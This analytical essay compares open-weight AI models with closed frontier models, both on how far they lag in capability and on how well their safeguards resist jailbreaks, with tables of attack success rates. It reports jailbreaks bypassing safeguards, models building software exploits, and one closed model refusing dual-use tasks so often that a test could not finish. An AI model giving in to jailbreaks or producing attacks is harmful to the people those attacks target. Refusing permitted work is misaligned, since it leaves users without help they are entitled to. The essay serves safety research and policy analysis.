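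Private benchmarks also give longer lags. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% in CAISI's tests, compared with 79% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at programming than Opus 4.7, a later model. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had likewise tuned Kimi K3 to the usual benchmarks at some expense to its general ability, though he works for Anthropic, a competitor. Epoch acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. For both reasons, its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

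Epoch averages an open model's lag over the time it remains the best open model. If a model arrives three months behind and stays the best for two months, its lag grows from three months to five and averages four. AISI and CAISI measure the lag only at a model's release, so their method should give shorter lags than Epoch's, other things being equal.

Epoch's and CAISI's estimates of the gap are closer in points than in months. Epoch found an average gap of eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. CAISI likewise found that V4 Pro resembled GPT-5 at a time when GPT-5.5 was the best model it had tested.

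### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's hacking figures support the first half of the claim. So does its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other groups' data to conclude that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch's figures don't support it. Epoch put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly by 2026.

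The hacking lag may have stopped shrinking too. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's figure comes from different tests, so the two figures don't prove that the lag grew between July and October. But AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight developers would match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

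Together, the estimates show no clear trend. Followers have stayed roughly three to eight months behind a fast-moving frontier, so they are keeping pace, but it is doubtful that they are catching up.

Even if the lag stays constant, the danger can grow, because the followers' models keep becoming useful for new things. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but the change is real. A study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. R1 could do much less for an attacker, so its weak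 refusals mattered less.

### Eight results and no common test

No index comparable to Epoch's measures safeguards. Two further tests, from the second half of 2026, are both unfavourable to Z.ai.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but built exploits when the request included no criminal purpose.

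The other test was of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had held back for two weeks of safety work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models running with their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which chose the attacks and sells Claude. Claude's safeguards probably include filters that a downloaded GLM-5.3 lacks, so the comparison has the same limits as CAISI's comparison of R1-0528 with hosted models.

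The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. Percentages are attack success rates.

| Model | Test | Follower | Frontier models | Safeguard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Cisco, automated jailbreaks | 100% | 26% (o1-preview) | 74 points |
| R1 | DeepSeek, collected jailbreaks, no filter | 85.9% | 12.1% (o1) | 74 points |
| R1-0528 | CAISI, one common jailbreak | 94% | 8% | 86 points |
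| V4 Pro preview | FAR.AI, jailbreaks | 98–100% | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, malicious hacking requests, best of 30 jailbreaks | Refused most | No exact figure | Under 50 points |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI, dual-use tasks | Refused none | Opus 4.7 refused too many hacking tasks to finish | Very large for hacking |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, exploits and network attack | Safeguards didn't stop it | Tested with filters off | Unknown |
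| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, simple bypasses | 64–100% | 0% | 64–100 points |

Each row uses a different test, so the rows can't show a trend. Even the two 74-point rows for R1 match partly by luck, because Cisco and DeepSeek used different attacks and different versions of o1.

CAISI's results make it likely that safety really improved between DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. But these models come from different developers, and DeepSeek's own V4 Pro shows no sign of a similar improvement under attack.

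Capability lags and safeguard gaps are also hard to compare because lags are measured in months and gaps in percentage points. Safeguard gaps can be expressed in months too, as the age of the newest frontier model that resisted attacks no better than the follower. Tests from early 2025 allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o, first released eight months before R1, resisted Cisco's jailbreaks more often than R1 did. In Arrieta and colleagues' test, GPT-4, from March 2023, also gave fewer unsafe answers than R1's 70B version, and only GPT-3.5 among OpenAI's models seemed worse.

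R1 was at least about eight months behind in safeguards on one test, and its distilled version was nearly two years behind on the other. In capability, R1 was a little over four months behind o1-preview. OpenAI had updated its older models since their release, so the safeguard figures could be several months too high. Even so, they suggest that in early 2025 DeepSeek was further behind in safeguards than in capability. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a 2026 model. Getting one would mean running the same set of attacks on GLM-5.3 and on every leading American model since about 2024.

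### Cases that separate the explanations

R1 was a fast-follower, open-weight, Chinese model, so R1 alone isn't enough to tell which of these traits mattered. Other models combine the three differently.

| Model | From a follower? | Open weights? | Chinese? | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% in Cisco's test |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29.7% in DeepSeek's test, level with GPT-4o |
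| Llama-3.1-405B | Arguably | Yes | No | 96% in Cisco's test |
| gpt-oss (larger version) | No | Yes | No | Jailbreaks added 3.3 points to its unsafe responses in MLCommons' test |
| GPT-4o | No | No | No | 86% in Cisco's test |
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | No | No | FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | No | No | FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks |

A universal jailbreak is one that works on almost any harmful request. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of them in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

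A developer can neglect safeguards, or build ones that fail, without being behind its competitors. GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard model when Cisco tested it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher ECI score than any earlier model when Google released it, but both were weak under attack.

xAI shows that a follower can have the same troubles without being Chinese or releasing its weights. The American company's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above OpenAI's o3, less than three months after o3 came out. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 but published a model card with safety results only on 20 August, six weeks later. It had launched Grok 3 that February without one. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, xAI's overall grade was below those of Z.ai and Alibaba, and it failed on current harms. xAI published its results much sooner than DeepSeek did for R1, but in both cases customers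 got the model first.

This is the best evidence that the hurry to catch up itself has some effect on safety. But it comes from only one company, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has long advertised Grok as a model that refuses less than its rivals. xAI's weak safety record may reflect his preferences more than the pressure to catch up.

**Releasing weights.** The contrast between gpt-oss and Llama-3.1 shows that open weights alone don't determine how a model responds to a prompt.

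Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that users would alter the model to remove its refusals. It therefore fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then measured what it could do. OpenAI reported that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. These are OpenAI's own results, and they concern the harm that one model could do in 2025. But they address the most important question for an open-weight release, which is how dangerous the model could become after someone alters it.

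OpenAI had less to lose from this test because gpt-oss wasn't its best model. The larger version scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scores 150. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have usually published the weights of their flagships, so if one of them failed such a test, it would have to withhold the model its reputation depends on.

The Next Web, citing Graham Webster of Stanford, reports that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. This emphasis can't explain why Alibaba and Tencent had much better results than other Chinese companies in early 2025, or the results of the American models Llama and Grok. The rules allowed companies to neglect safeguards against catastrophic misuse but didn't force them to.

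American policy has a similar gap. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking risks reportedly didn't cover open-weight models at the time.

A company with few safety specialists will probably run fewer tests and publish less. This is plausible for DeepSeek, but company size predicts results poorly. Meta and Google have enormous resources, yet attacks still succeeded against Llama-3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training R1 to refuse direct requests needn't have taken many people, since Huawei and Zhejiang University apparently did it within eight months on another company's model. Team size should matter more for resistance to skilled attackers, because developers need people to find new attacks and train against them. Without comparable staff numbers for the companies, this remains a guess.

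### What distillation copies

Distillation could let a follower copy a leader's abilities without its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that models built this way were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

A developer who wants to copy a model's programming skill sends it programming tasks and trains a new model on the answers. The answers contain few refusals because few of the tasks call for one, and the developer can delete any that appear. The training data also leaves out any filter that runs outside the original model. The new model therefore learns to program without learning when to refuse.

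But the new model also misses whatever the original refuses to provide. The Decoder suggested this as an explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. A pure copy should therefore be easy to misuse but not very good at the most closely guarded tasks. Kimi K3 fits this reasonably well, though its results could have other causes.

GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. It refused malicious requests more reliably than other Chinese open-weight models, yet researchers at Graphistry, a security firm, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios. Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to a request for comment. If GLM-5.2 was distilled, it could even have learned to refuse from Claude's refusals, provided Z.ai left them in the training data. If it wasn't, Z.ai came within months of the frontier without copying, and distillation isn't needed to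 explain the short lag.

Training on another model's output could explain either weak or strong refusals, so it doesn't explain much by itself. The only controlled evidence comes from R1's own distilled models. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama on R1's output, Llama's refusals weakened. But R1 had weak safeguards, so the result doesn't show what happens with a teacher that has stronger ones, such as Claude. A researcher could test this by training two copies of one base model on Claude's answers, with the refusals removed from one copy's training data, and comparing how well the two resist attacks.

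### Why competition might keep the gap open

None of these explanations is enough alone, but two pressures would keep a gap open even if every developer were equally competent and well-meaning.

Competition rewards capability sooner and more visibly than safety. Customers can compare benchmark scores and prices on the day a model comes out. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Poor resistance to jailbreaks doesn't raise a customer's bill, and the people it harms are usually not the customers. Excessive refusals, however, annoy customers immediately. A follower with only a few months to establish itself therefore has a strong incentive to work on capability first and leave safeguards for the next version.

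The other pressure is that developers can't repair weights after releasing them. Suppose half of the known jailbreaks work on both an open-weight model and a closed one at launch. If the closed model's developer blocks a tenth of those that still work each month, about 14% of the known jailbreaks will work on it after a year, while 50% will still work on every old copy of the open-weight model. In practice attackers find new jailbreaks for both, so neither figure would hold exactly. The developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can fix the faults that FAR.AI found, but Z.ai can't fix the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

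A developer also can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies of a model, and the refusals trained into the weights did little to hinder AISI's tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of the short hacking tasks, but AISI got past those refusals by retrying a few times.

GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence that good intentions are not enough. Z.ai recognised the danger, delayed releasing the weights and worked with security partners, but Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards most of the time.

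### Why it might still be a choice

Despite competition, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appears to have had better defences against jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. It was also probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, so its safeguards evidently didn't keep it from leading. Its failures on dual-use tasks partly reflect policy, since Z.ai may want it to help security teams.

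DeepSeek-R1-Safe and V4 Pro both reportedly refused all or nearly all direct harmful requests while remaining capable, so competition didn't make R1's weakness against such requests unavoidable.

Late in 2026, Moonshot and Tencent gave up some of their models' hacking ability, and Alibaba gave up open weights for its flagship model, even though hacking ability and open weights both help companies compete. If the government's proposed export rules influenced these decisions, then companies do respond to incentives, but governments can change those incentives within months.

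This argument is much stronger for direct requests than for jailbreaks. Even Google and xAI, which can run filters and repair their models, hadn't solved jailbreaks. A developer can't simply choose to prevent them in an open-weight model, because nobody has yet built a defence that does so.

A developer can choose when to release a model's weights and how much dangerous capability they contain. AISI treats the capability lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened that time by about a tenth.
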